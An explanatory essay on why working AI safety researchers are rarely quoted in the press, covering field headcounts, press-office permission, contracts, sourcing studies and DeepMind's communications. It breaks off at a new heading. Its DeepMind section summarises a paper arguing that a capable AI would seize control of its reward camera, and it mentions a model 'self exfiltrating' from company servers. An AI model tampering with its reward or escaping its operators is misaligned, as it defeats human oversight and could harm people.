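# Why working AI safety researchers are rarely quoted in the press

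## Who safety researchers are and how a quote reaches print

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems safe. It includes alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, as well as testing models for dangerous abilities and studying how they work inside. Working safety researchers are people who currently do this for a living. Many work at labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models. News stories about the dangers of AI tend to feature chief executives, famous scientists and campaigners. Working safety researchers seem to appear much less often. Whether this is so, and why, depends partly on who employs them and partly on what has to happen before a newspaper quotes them.

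### What they do, where, and how many there are

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, places most of the work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, researchers experiment on current models. They might test whether a model will deceive its user, then look for a way to stop the behaviour. Others do interpretability, which means working out why a model does what it does and explaining it in terms a person can follow. Nearly all of this involves a lot of programming. Theorists spend more time on proofs, looking for properties that would make a future system safe and for ways to check that a system has them.

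According to the guide, people in the field disagree strongly about which approaches will work, so nobody can speak for all of them. The guide also says that much relevant work is not labeled "safety", so a reporter who searches for that word will miss some of the people who do it.

The most detailed public headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), is an online forum post that estimates the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy. Its author listed some 70 technical organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then made "an intuitive guess". The largest employer on the list is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Among the nonprofits that evaluate models for dangerous abilities,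 METR has 31 and Apollo Research 19. University groups mostly have between three and twenty people.

The lab figures look low. One commenter under the post put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40. Another noted that the author's revisions to past years had all been upward, and estimated from this that the current total might be short by 50 to 100%. The author attributed the revisions to a longer list of organisations and a simpler model of how they grow, but conceded that the method misses staff who work on safety only some of the time. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that, by her own rough estimate, the people focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred, compared with the forum post's total of 90 for Meta and the three labs above. She was counting "safety-oriented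 roles", which probably include more than research.

So the number was somewhere between 600 and 1,200 in late 2025, and it is presumably higher now, since the field was growing by about 21% a year according to the post. The estimate is good enough as an order of magnitude, but it would be weak support for an argument that depends on the exact share at each lab.

### From the phone call to the page

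A reporter who has a day to write about a new model that behaved badly in a test needs a source. A source is any person or document that a story takes information from, whether or not the reporter quotes it.

A reporter will probably start with the names she already has. A researcher listed in the middle of a paper's many authors is passed over at this point and never hears about it. If she has no names, she can easily ask the company for an expert. The Online News Association's *Sources*, part of a guide to journalistic ethics, warns against this, noting that a drug's maker is unlikely to put a reporter in touch with someone who thinks the drug is dangerous. An AI lab is presumably also unlikely to refer her to its more worried employees.

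Even if a reporter finds the person who ran the test, that person usually needs permission to talk if they work at a company of any size. The press office, which decides which employees speak to reporters and about what, can agree, offer an executive instead, send a written statement, or let the deadline pass. Government employees usually need permission too, but professors can usually discuss their own research without it.

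Some researchers avoid journalists even when no press office stops them from talking. *Talking to journalists*, an essay by a writer who likes dealing with the press, describes a common view among the writer's acquaintances that journalists are "frequently dishonorable and dangerous". A reporter who covers AI found a similar attitude on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write. In *How to Talk to Journalists*, the reporter sums up the forum's earlier advice as "Don't" and sets out to replace it.

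People mostly fear being misquoted. The same reporter argues in *Why Talk to Journalists* that this happens less often than they expect, and that a source who stays silent leaves the subject to the labs' public relations staff. A reader objected that even if only one statement in ten came out wrong, it might be the one that mattered most. The reporter replied that errors are concentrated in the parts of a story that get the least scrutiny, such as a rushed explanation of what a transformer is (the design behind most language models), and that sources seldom care much about those parts. That answer is less reassuring for a researcher whose whole contribution is technical than for someone with a political point to make.

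### Two kinds of contract

Contracts can also keep researchers quiet, and unlike a press office, they can bind people who have already left the company. A nondisclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even based only on public facts or personal opinion.

Suppose a former employee says, "The company published its safety tests three weeks after it released the model, and I think that was reckless." This doesn't break a nondisclosure agreement, because both dates are public, but "I think that was reckless" breaks a non-disparagement agreement. Leaked praise for an unreleased model would break only the nondisclosure agreement. Most companies with trade secrets use nondisclosure agreements, and few people find that sinister. Non-disparagement agreements affect the news more directly, because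 a reporter who calls a safety researcher very often wants an opinion of the employer. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, contained a non-disparagement clause.

### Agreeing the terms

If the researcher is free and willing to talk, the reporter and researcher agree on how the reporter may use what the researcher says. A reporting textbook from Oxford University Press lists four levels of attribution.

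| Term | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|
| On the record | The speaker's words, with name and title |
| On background | The words or their substance, with an agreed description in place of the name |
| On deep background | The information, with no attribution at all |
| Off the record | Nothing from the conversation itself |

Everything a source says is on the record unless the reporter agreed otherwise before hearing it. A source who says something rash and then adds "off the record" is relying on the reporter's kindness. Even if the reporter agrees to restrictions, the information may still be published. The Associated Press news agency generally allows its staff to take what they learn to other people and try to get it on the record from them, according to its guidance from the 2000s. Because reporters use terms like "off the record" loosely, *How to Talk to Journalists* advises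 sources to avoid the jargon and ask what name or description the reporter will attach to the information, and whether she will quote or paraphrase them. The answers aren't legally binding, but reporters keep to them because a reputation for breaking promises to sources would end their careers.

A researcher who may not speak by name can try to speak on background, but that works much better for facts than for judgements. AP's *When is it ok to use anonymous sources* permits unnamed material only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, if it is vital to the report, and if the source will give it on no other terms. A manager must approve, and AP routinely wants a second independent source. Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows a story based on a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases. Under AP's rule, an unnamed researcher could say that a model failed a test in March,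 but the claim that its successor may be beyond anyone's control is an opinion about the future and needs a named source. Much of what safety researchers have to say is opinion of this kind. AP does make room for whistleblowers who would lose their jobs, but its examples are things like war crimes and official abuses, which are not closely comparable to a pessimistic forecast.

NBCU Academy's *On the Record, Off the Record Explained by Chuck Todd*, a training page from the American broadcaster NBCUniversal, has the reporter and her editor agree on how to describe an unnamed source. A more precise description is more convincing to readers but makes the source easier to identify. "An employee" hides a person well in a bank with 50,000 staff, but at an AI company, "a safety researcher" may fit only a few dozen people, who all know one another's opinions.

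### What survives the edit

The reporter now has her notes and room for perhaps one sentence from them. Reuters tells its staff that quotations are sacrosanct and that they may delete only a redundant word or clause, and only if the sense does not change. It also warns that selective quotation can be unbalanced, which is the greater danger for research. A careful speaker says what the model did, then explains what instructions it had, in how many trials it did so, and how much the test differed from ordinary use. A reporter can quote the first sentence accurately and leave out the rest.

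The researcher will not see the story before it is published. Kent, in *What to expect when you're interviewed by AP*, explains that the agency does not show interviewees the story or let them edit their quotes, though a reporter may choose to check one. Reuters has much the same policy. Some publications let sources approve quotations, and others forbid this. This is uncomfortable for someone used to reading every draft of a joint paper.

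An editor then cuts the reporter's draft. *How to Talk to Journalists* describes interviewees who lowered their voices and asked to go off the record, only to share a mild doubt about some university's approach to robotics software, which no editor would have printed. Details also get lost between source, reporter and editor even when the reporter has fully understood them, so the piece advises sources to choose one to three points in advance and repeat them. A researcher who instead gives a balanced forty-minute account of a difficult result may find none of it in print.

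Readers can't tell from a published story why it quotes no safety researcher. The reporter may never have called, the press office may have refused, the researcher may have been afraid to speak, a contract may have prevented it, or an editor may have cut the quote for space.

### Interviews, posts and unnamed help

A researcher's words can also reach the public without an interview. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. A reporter can quote a post like that, or a research paper, without calling the writer or agreeing on terms. The writer's employer may have rules about posts and papers too, but it cannot refuse a particular reporter.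 Without an interview, though, the writer has no say in the context and the reporter does not get to ask what the writer meant.

Other researchers help with a story without being named in it. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* points out that "anonymous" is a slightly misleading word for them, because the journalist nearly always knows who they are. Their help can matter a good deal. *Why Talk to Journalists* describes a CNN story about a suicide linked to ChatGPT, in which one unnamed former OpenAI employee supplied the connection to wider worries about safety. A source on deep background leaves even less trace. Counting the names in news stories will miss these people. It will pick up Coxon, but his name alone doesn't show whether a reporter ever spoke to him.

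### The claim to test

The claim is that reporters who cover AI interview working safety researchers and quote them by name less often than they do executives, celebrated scientists and campaigners. In September 2026, for example, the American broadcaster NPR published *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions in the debate. The picture at the top shows Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the White House adviser David Sacks, the political strategist Steve Bannon and three prominent scientists, Timnit Gebru, Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. None of the six is a working safety researcher. But editors choose faces that readers will recognise, so the picture doesn't show whom reporters call.

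If safety researchers are rarely quoted, the small size of the field cannot be the whole explanation, because the leading labs have only a few chief executives and the press quotes them often. The labs' press offices cannot be the whole explanation either, because they don't control researchers who work elsewhere. By the 2025 headcount, about six in seven technical safety staff work outside the big labs. Even if the labs employ a few hundred, as Olson's estimate suggests, more than half of the field is still outside them.

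## Who gets quoted in AI news, and why the same names recur

Several teams have counted who appears in news stories about AI, and most found more sources from companies than from any other group. None of the teams had a separate category for safety researchers. A researcher who tests models at Anthropic counts as industry, as does the company's chief executive, and a professor who works on alignment counts as academia, as does one who works on robot arms. The counts can therefore show whether reporters rely on executives and familiar names, but not how often they quote safety researchers.

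### British news before ChatGPT

*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, presents a 2018 study of eight months of AI stories in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry accounted for 33% of sources, nearly twice the share of academics and six times the share of government. Most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior people. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

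The institute first described the 33% as a share of articles and, a year later, as a share of individual sources. These could differ a lot, since an article can have several sources. The Musk figure counts references to him, so many of those stories may not quote him.

This was also a different kind of news, since nobody would expect a story about a running shoe to quote a safety researcher. But the study does show that British reporters were already going to executives for AI stories years before most readers had heard of OpenAI.

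The institute's follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), is more useful because everyone in its sample was an expert. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI scholars with university email addresses in the UK, and the same number in the US. They then searched 34 British and 80 American outlets for each name, in articles from 1980 to September 2019. They excluded one British scholar for whom they couldn't get reliable data, and Alan Turing, who had hundreds of news mentions but died in 1954.

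| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars in the sample | 149 | 150 |
| Share of news mentions going to the ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Share of academic citations going to those same ten | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Share of news mentions going to the ten most cited | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Scholars with no news mentions at all | 92 | 84 |
| Share of news mentions going to scholars with a company job | 56.6% | 71.9% |

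Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often scholars were cited and how often they were mentioned in the news. Ten scholars chosen at random would be expected to get about 6.7% of the mentions. The ten most cited British scholars got barely more than that, and the ten most cited Americans got less. Citations are a rough measure of standing, since they favour textbook authors and members of very large research teams, but some relationship ought to have shown up if reporters had been looking for the people whom other scientists rate most highly.

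Scholars who had a job at a company were mentioned in the news more often. Only 20 of the British scholars and 29 of the Americans had one, but on average they got about 8 times as many mentions as their colleagues in the UK and 11 times as many in the US. Brennen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for citations, gender, discipline and length of career, which put the advantage at about 35 times in the UK and 21 times in the US. The direction is clear, but these larger figures are very uncertain. Taking the published standard errors at face value, the British figure could be anything from about 11 to about 108.

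It is less clear whether working for a company caused the extra press attention. Companies were hiring prominent academics at the time, so some of these scholars may have got the company job because they were already well known. One British journalist told the team that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". The sample also included some people who were hardly academics, such as Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and qualified because his Google Scholar profile listed a university address. Some of the advantage of "industry-affiliated scholars" may therefore come from the attention the press usually gives chief executives.

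If a company job brings press attention, safety researchers at the labs should appear in the news more than those at universities and nonprofits, because the labs have professional publicity staff. But this depends on those staff putting safety researchers forward.

### American newspapers, 2021 to 2024

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, recorded which kinds of people were cited in 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the 208, 155 cited someone from a company and 134 cited an expert with no company tie. Politicians and officials were cited in 35, former company employees in 32, and activists in 8.

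The gap between companies and outside experts is narrower here than in the British study, although the units differ and half of the American sample came from a business newspaper. The results also go against one part of the claim. Campaigners hardly appeared, and four times as many articles cited former employees, including Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her. But there was little for a safety researcher to comment on. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and almost none used the word "superintelligence".

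In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined AI articles that *The New York Times* published from January to March 2024, when such fears were widely reported. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, as did 61% of the people mentioned. Civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups, supplied 6% of the people quoted, according to Barakat's summary of the study, *Selective Perspectives*. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received the most coverage.

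Barakat does not give the number of articles in her sample, so it is hard to tell how precise the 67% is. The margin of error would be nine points either way if she coded 100 quoted people, and three if she coded 1,000. The quarter was also unusual because Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February, which must have added to the coverage of both men.

She also read the quotations themselves and found that the newspaper tended to call industry people "AI experts" when they talked about what a technology could do. It called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and usually presented people from universities and nonprofits as sceptics, whatever they had said. Safety researchers don't fit these categories very well, because those at labs are insiders with a sceptic's message, and those at nonprofits may know more about a model's failures than most of the company's staff do.

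### The German exception, and other European counts

In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) used software and human coders to analyse stories about text generators such as ChatGPT in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. Scientists and entrepreneurs appeared almost equally often, so the complaint that business dominates AI news is not true everywhere.

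They also classified speakers by kind of expertise, which nobody seems to have tried before for AI. The categories were practical knowledge of how to build or use the technology, scientific knowledge of how it works, and professional assessment of its effects. Practical knowledge of AI development, often tied to companies, dominated the coverage. This fits the even balance between scientists and entrepreneurs, presumably because many university scientists also build AI systems. The team thought the newspapers lacked independent evaluation of how the technology works.

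That is the closest any of these counts comes to counting safety researchers, since independent evaluation is roughly what METR and Apollo Research do. It still isn't very close, because the scientific category would also include a linguist explaining why chatbots make things up, and a safety researcher at a lab might be counted in the practical category.

Lüders and colleagues also cite an older American study of 399 newspaper articles, published by Chuan and colleagues in 2019. It found that 64.7% of the articles used someone from a business as a source, 29.1% used a researcher and 23.6% used another kind of expert, such as an ethicist. The gap between business sources and experts looks much smaller if this last group is counted with the researchers.

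*Voices and Media Frames in the Public Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined Swiss, German, British and American coverage from November 2020 to November 2022. It found that business people and scientists were both prominent, and that journalists provided much of the context. The researchers coded articles by hand and also used software that picks out names. The software overstated the role of politicians, because a story can name a minister without quoting them.

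In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, the largest count of all, Tsimpoukis used software to find the names that recur together in 13,795 articles published by nine French national newspapers between 2012 and mid-2022. From 2016 to 2019 these names fell into four clusters: big technology companies with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, French and European politicians, carmakers, and the defence and aerospace industry. The clusters are good evidence of whom French AI stories were about, but weaker evidence of whom French reporters interviewed.

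Two of these studies came out in 2026, but the news coverage they examine ends in April 2024. All the studies are somewhat out of date as a description of AI news today, because none of their counts includes coverage from 2025 or later. They therefore miss September 2026, when news organisations around the world quoted several safety researchers.

### What a direct count would need

A proper count of who gets quoted in AI news wouldn't be very hard to do, since the articles are fairly easy to get. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in six countries. They sorted the harms described in these articles into types of risk, such as misuse by criminals or damage to the economy, but did not record whom the articles quoted.

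A count aimed at safety researchers would have to record roughly the following for every person in every article.

| What to record | Possible values | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| How the person appears | Quoted, paraphrased, only named, only pictured | People who say nothing count as voices |
| Job on the day of publication | Working safety researcher, other AI researcher, executive, celebrated scientist, campaigner, former employee, official, other | Safety researchers vanish into industry or academia |
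| Employer | Lab, government, nonprofit, university, other | Press-office rules look like a habit of reporters, or the reverse |
| Where the words came from | Interview, company statement, public post, research paper, another news story | A copied post looks like an interview |
| Identification | By name, by description only | Unnamed researchers drop out |
| Subject of the article | Safety finding, product, policy, staff dispute, other | A story about a phone counts against safety researchers |

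A coder counting quotes would have to look up each person's job in staff pages and publications, because an article may say only "an AI researcher". The coder would also need a rule for people who fit two categories. Dario Amodei did safety research before he ran Anthropic and still often talks about it, but the coder should classify him as a chief executive because that is his job. Otherwise the count would exaggerate how often the press quotes safety researchers.

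Two people coding the same article should get the same answer. Vicsek and colleagues trained three graduate students and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Scores were generally above 0.80, which is high. A language model could do some of the coding. Allaham and colleagues used one to pick out articles that described an effect of AI, and tested it on 300 articles they had labelled themselves. It scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Working out who had which job in March 2024 would be slower.

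The hardest part of measuring who gets quoted is deciding what to compare. Suppose reporters quoted three chief executives 200 times and 600 safety researchers 100 times. The executives would be quoted twice as often in total and 400 times as often per person, but this would prove little, because no one expects each researcher at METR to appear in the newspapers as often as Altman. A better test would take only articles that report a particular safety finding and check whether they quote anyone who did the work. The result would still need a baseline from another field. If newspapers quote an author in most stories about new cancer studies but in few stories about new AI tests, the cause is something specific to AI. Similar rates would mean that reporters treat safety researchers much as they treat cancer researchers.

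### One sentence and 350 signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including safety researchers at labs, universities and nonprofits.

*The New York Times* and the BBC named the same five of the more than 350 signatories. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran the three best-known labs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. None of the five did safety research for a living at the time, although Bengio was starting to shift his work toward it.

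Newsrooms shared responsibility for this with the Center for AI Safety, which had put the same five people at the top of its list of signatures. A campaign that wants coverage will lead with people editors recognise, and a reporter with an hour to write the story has little reason to read down to the ninetieth name.

*The New York Times* also quoted Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. He does technical safety research, runs an organisation and argues for policies in public, so a coder could reasonably call him a safety researcher, an executive or a campaigner. That decision determines whether this small tally includes one safety researcher or none.

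Two reports are too few to generalize from, and the statement is a special case because it was newsworthy for who signed it. Safety researchers had been saying much the same thing for years, and the sentence would probably have received a fraction of the attention with 350 unfamiliar names under it. Similarly, Tsimpoukis found that the vocabulary of expert warnings became unusually common in French newspapers in 2015, and connects this with an open letter about autonomous weapons whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Musk. Famous signatories can get a subject into the newspapers, but they also tend to be the people named in the coverage, which leaves less room for others.

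### Why reporters go back to the same people

The best evidence on why journalists return to the same sources comes from interviews that Brennen and colleagues held with 17 technology journalists in the UK. The main reason was lack of time. A new source takes effort to find and may turn out to be useless, whereas a familiar one is known to answer the phone and give usable quotes. One journalist described the habit, especially in broadcasting, of sticking too long with "somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well".

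Before a reporter with a story due at five contacts the press office, she has to work out whether an unfamiliar safety researcher named on a paper is a serious scientist or a crank. If the researcher then can't explain the result in two sentences, the reporter has lost an hour and has no quote. Hinton might not answer her call either, but neither she nor her editor needs to check who he is.

Reporters who know the field well can do this checking quickly. Many don't, because newsrooms have cut specialists and given science and technology stories to generalists. Brennen and colleagues cite earlier research that connects this change with the growing influence of elite and institutional sources. The connection makes sense, because a reporter who can't judge a researcher's work can still go by their job title.

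Even when reporters choose experts carefully, knowledge may count for less than one would hope. Lüders and colleagues review earlier research on the qualities that attract journalists to an expert, including reliability, prominence, good looks and concise speech. Some scholars add that a reporter who already has an argument looks for an expert who will support it. Researchers have given only brief attention to what the expert knows, which Lüders and colleagues consider a gap because they expect expertise to matter more when the subject is a new technology. Perhaps it does, but some British scholars have thousands of citations and no news mentions, which suggests that it doesn't matter enough.

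Reporters also copy from one another. Some of the British journalists admitted taking quotes from other outlets' stories or from press releases, and a tabloid reporter called this "basically bridging the line with stealing". A researcher quoted in one article is therefore likely to turn up in several more without giving another interview. This could account for a fair amount of the concentration in the 2019 figures, where ten scholars had most of the mentions but may not have given most of the interviews. Brennen and colleagues used their database to remove near-identical articles, but stories that another newspaper had rewritten would have stayed in.

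The pressure has hardly eased since then. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto blames shallow coverage on the speed of product releases and says the system "rewards what's new to the marketplace". Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, describes a "swarming effect", in which journalists chase a subject because everyone on their social media feed is discussing it. When many reporters want a comment on the same model on the same afternoon, the company's prepared statement is the only comment they can all get.

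Companies work hard to make this easy. One of the British journalists estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some of the 17 strongly denied writing stories from press releases, and others said they did it regularly. University press offices have become more professional, but many still can't match a large company's, and a nonprofit with 20 staff may have no press office.

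Reader recognition is the explanation people usually give first, but it has the least direct evidence. Journalists at tabloids and online outlets told Brennen and colleagues that traffic targets pushed them towards subjects that had done well before. A story about Musk presumably does well. But the journalists were talking about subjects rather than sources, and one said there was "no telling what's going to work".

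Some experts don't want to talk to the press, which would also produce this pattern. Brennen and colleagues acknowledge this reluctance but think journalists' habits explain more. They may be right, but their evidence was likely to favor that conclusion because they interviewed 17 journalists and only 5 researchers, all five of whom had agreed to an interview.

Outlets can change this habit a little. One British outlet had started to track the gender of its sources because, a journalist there said, "you always end up going back to certain people". An outlet could track its sources' job categories in the same way, to at least find out whether it relies too often on the same kinds of sources.

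### The case for quoting famous people

Reporters have good reasons besides convenience to quote executives and well-known scientists. Most readers can't assess an argument about extinction, but they can consider that Hinton believes it, that he helped invent the technology, and that he would look foolish if he were wrong. They learn almost nothing from reading that an unknown researcher at a nonprofit is worried, however good her work is.

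Reporters also quote executives because executives make the decisions. If a safety team wants to delay a model and the chief executive wants to release it, the chief executive can settle the matter, and the public has an interest in hearing why. An interview with the chief executive also creates a record that people can later use to compare promises with actions, which an interview with a member of the safety team can't replace.

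The counts don't establish that scientists should get most of the space. Lüders and colleagues explicitly decline to argue for more scientists to drown out the entrepreneurs. They want journalists to present a range of people with relevant knowledge, including people who build and sell the technology. How much risk a society should accept from AI is partly a question of values, on which a specialist in interpretability has no special authority.

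These are good arguments for quoting Altman about OpenAI's plans, but not about what a test showed. The person who ran the test is a better source for that, yet Barakat found industry insiders serving as the experts on such technical questions. The argument from reputation works when fame reflects the judgement of other scientists, as Hinton's does, but in the 2019 figures news mentions had no clear relation to citations.

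An article's tone also varies with its choice of sources. Of the 208 American articles Vicsek and colleagues sampled, 52 cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, and 71% of those mainly stressed benefits. Among the 41 articles that cited no such people, only 12% did. Part of this difference must come from the subject, since a product launch is good news anyway and may not attract outside comment. Journalists can supply criticism themselves, and costs still dominated in about a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties. But a reporter writing about a safety test usually can't do that, because she would need to know what the test left out. The people most likely to tell her are those who designed it or run similar tests elsewhere.

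## How Google DeepMind's press office handled talk of extinction

Researchers at AI labs usually need the press office's permission to tell a reporter what a safety test left out. In September 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported that Vishal Maini, who used to work in communications at DeepMind, said the lab had at one time barred public discussion of the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

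Maini was at DeepMind in September 2018, when he and the researcher Pedro Ortega wrote the blog post *Building safe artificial intelligence* with the lab's safety team. If he was describing something he saw himself, the ban probably applied at around that time. The post is at least consistent with it, since it explains a fair amount about how AI can go wrong but gives little sign that anyone at the lab worried about extinction. It divides AI safety into three problems: specifying what a system should do, making it robust to surprises, and being able to monitor and control it. Its examples include King Midas and a computer-game boat that circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

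In 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance that badly built AI would cause human extinction at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. The interview stayed online, but a ban on discussing extinction would have prevented a reporter's follow-up call.

A ban in 2018 could have had a respectable reason. Newspapers often illustrated stories about AI risk with pictures of the Terminator, and many machine learning researchers thought the subject was science fiction. A young safety team that wanted its colleagues to take it seriously might have preferred not to talk about extinction.

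Maini's job put him in a good position to know what the communications staff were told, although a former employee may remember an informal habit as a rule. The ban may also have covered only interviews and official posts. It can't have covered everything staff wrote by August 2022, when members of DeepMind's alignment team published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* on LessWrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. Eight members of the team recorded how far they agreed with each item on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.

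The post has a disclaimer that the opinions in it do not represent DeepMind, or even its other safety researchers. It also doesn't show which of the eight held which opinion. A reporter could have quoted one of them, but only as the view of an unidentified member of a small team, which few editors would want.

### The 2022 paper

Also in August 2022, *AI Magazine* published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Cohen and Osborne were at Oxford. Hutter worked at DeepMind and was a professor at the Australian National University.

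The paper is about what a very capable AI would do if its developers trained it with rewards. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the AI as its reward, and the AI learns to act in ways that raise the reward. Everything the AI has seen so far is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera.

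A capable AI would have reason to test which theory is right, and it could do so by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the second theory is correct, and the state of the world matters to the AI only as a threat to the camera. The AI then has a reason to take control of the camera and stop people from taking it back. Spending more energy on protecting the camera would always make it slightly more secure. People need some of that energy to grow food, and they would be competing for it with an AI that plans much better than they do.

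Cohen, Hutter and Osborne concluded that a catastrophe is likely, not just possible, if their assumptions hold. They assume that the AI is at least as good as people at forming theories about the world, that it has no strong built-in preference for the theory its developers intended, and that it loses little by running the experiment with the card. They also assume that an AI could beat us, in which case they expect a sufficiently advanced one to do so. A critic can reject any of these assumptions, and the researchers list ways of building AI that might avoid the problem, such as training it to imitate people.

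In September the technology site Motherboard covered the paper under a headline that identified one of its authors as a DeepMind researcher. DeepMind asked Motherboard to remove the company's name. It said that the journal had mistakenly listed DeepMind as Hutter's affiliation, that he had done the work in his university post, and that the authors had asked for a correction.

The paper may well have been university work rather than a company project. Many DeepMind researchers also have university posts, and this paper had two Oxford authors and was about an imaginary box. The request didn't suppress the paper, which stayed in print with Hutter's name on it. But the company had an obvious interest in the correction, and its press office probably wouldn't have acted so quickly if a journal had wrongly credited DeepMind with something good, such as a cure for malaria.

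The correction changed only how Hutter was described. His knowledge of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was the same, and he had supervised Legg's doctorate. But "a DeepMind researcher says AI could kill everyone" is a much bigger story than "a professor in Canberra says AI could kill everyone", because it suggests that someone inside the company has seen something alarming. In this case the smaller story was more accurate, because the argument is theoretical and uses no inside knowledge. The same correction would do more harm to a paper based on tests of a company's own models, because there the author's affiliation explains how they got their evidence.

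### How permission works

A press office can keep most researchers quiet about a subject without banning it. One lab researcher who gives interviews wrote on a forum that staff get permission to talk to the media if the communications department trusts them to be careful. The researcher called this a "repeated game", in which someone who causes a mess will not get permission again, and said that talking to the media without permission is a much more serious offence than posting something provocative that goes viral.

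The researcher's example of careful wording is saying "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center" for a model that copies itself out of the company's computers. The first phrase is much harder to use in a hostile article, but also in a friendly one, because most readers won't know what it means. The habits that help researchers keep their permission to speak therefore also make them less quotable.

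Podcast guests may talk for hours, but according to the same account, company communications departments often require the right to edit the episode. The podcast usually agrees because it wants more guests from the company. The researcher thought that even with these limits, staff could now say a fair amount about the dangers being real, and that cooperating was right. Another forum user replied that a researcher who wants the world to stop building AI but can't say so misleads the public by staying.

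The press office also decides what the company wants to talk about. In August 2025, Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* profiled Amanda Carl Pratt, who oversees corporate and strategic communications at Google DeepMind. She said the company wanted to keep its lead in areas such as AlphaFold, its protein-structure program. Another priority was to help people understand AGI, including "why we're doing it and how we can do it responsibly". She also told Axios that she worried about hype in the industry.

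Because this message assumes that the company will build AGI, it fits a safety researcher who works on the "responsibly" part very well, but not one who doubts that anyone can build AGI responsibly. The press office could offer reporters the first researcher without having to tell the second to be quiet.

The case of Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, shows how hard it is to see this kind of selection from outside. In a long interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, Shah said the arguments for catastrophic misalignment justify putting "a significant amount of effort into averting it". But he found significant holes in every argument that it was likely, and didn't expect it by default. Wiblin pushed back on this optimism.

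There is no reason to think Shah said anything he didn't believe. He is a working safety researcher with a carefully argued opinion, and he was allowed to discuss catastrophe at length. But his opinion is also the one a press office would be happiest to approve, so the interview doesn't show what would happen to a colleague who put the risk at 50%.

Reviewing papers before publication is another form of control. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one draft. The extra review may not have applied to DeepMind, which was then more separate from Google's other research groups. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its own review and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The main motive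 seems to have been to keep useful ideas from competitors, but such delays can also keep reporters from finding researchers through their papers.

Some communications staff later regret what they left out. Dex Hunter-Torricke helped shape DeepMind's public messages in the years after ChatGPT, and had earlier worked with Mark Zuckerberg and for Elon Musk's SpaceX. He left in late 2025 to campaign for restraints on the industry. "I only told half the story," he told TIME. But he was talking about 15 years at several companies, and he now has a cause to promote, so his remark only weakly supports Maini's more specific claim.

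### The case for control

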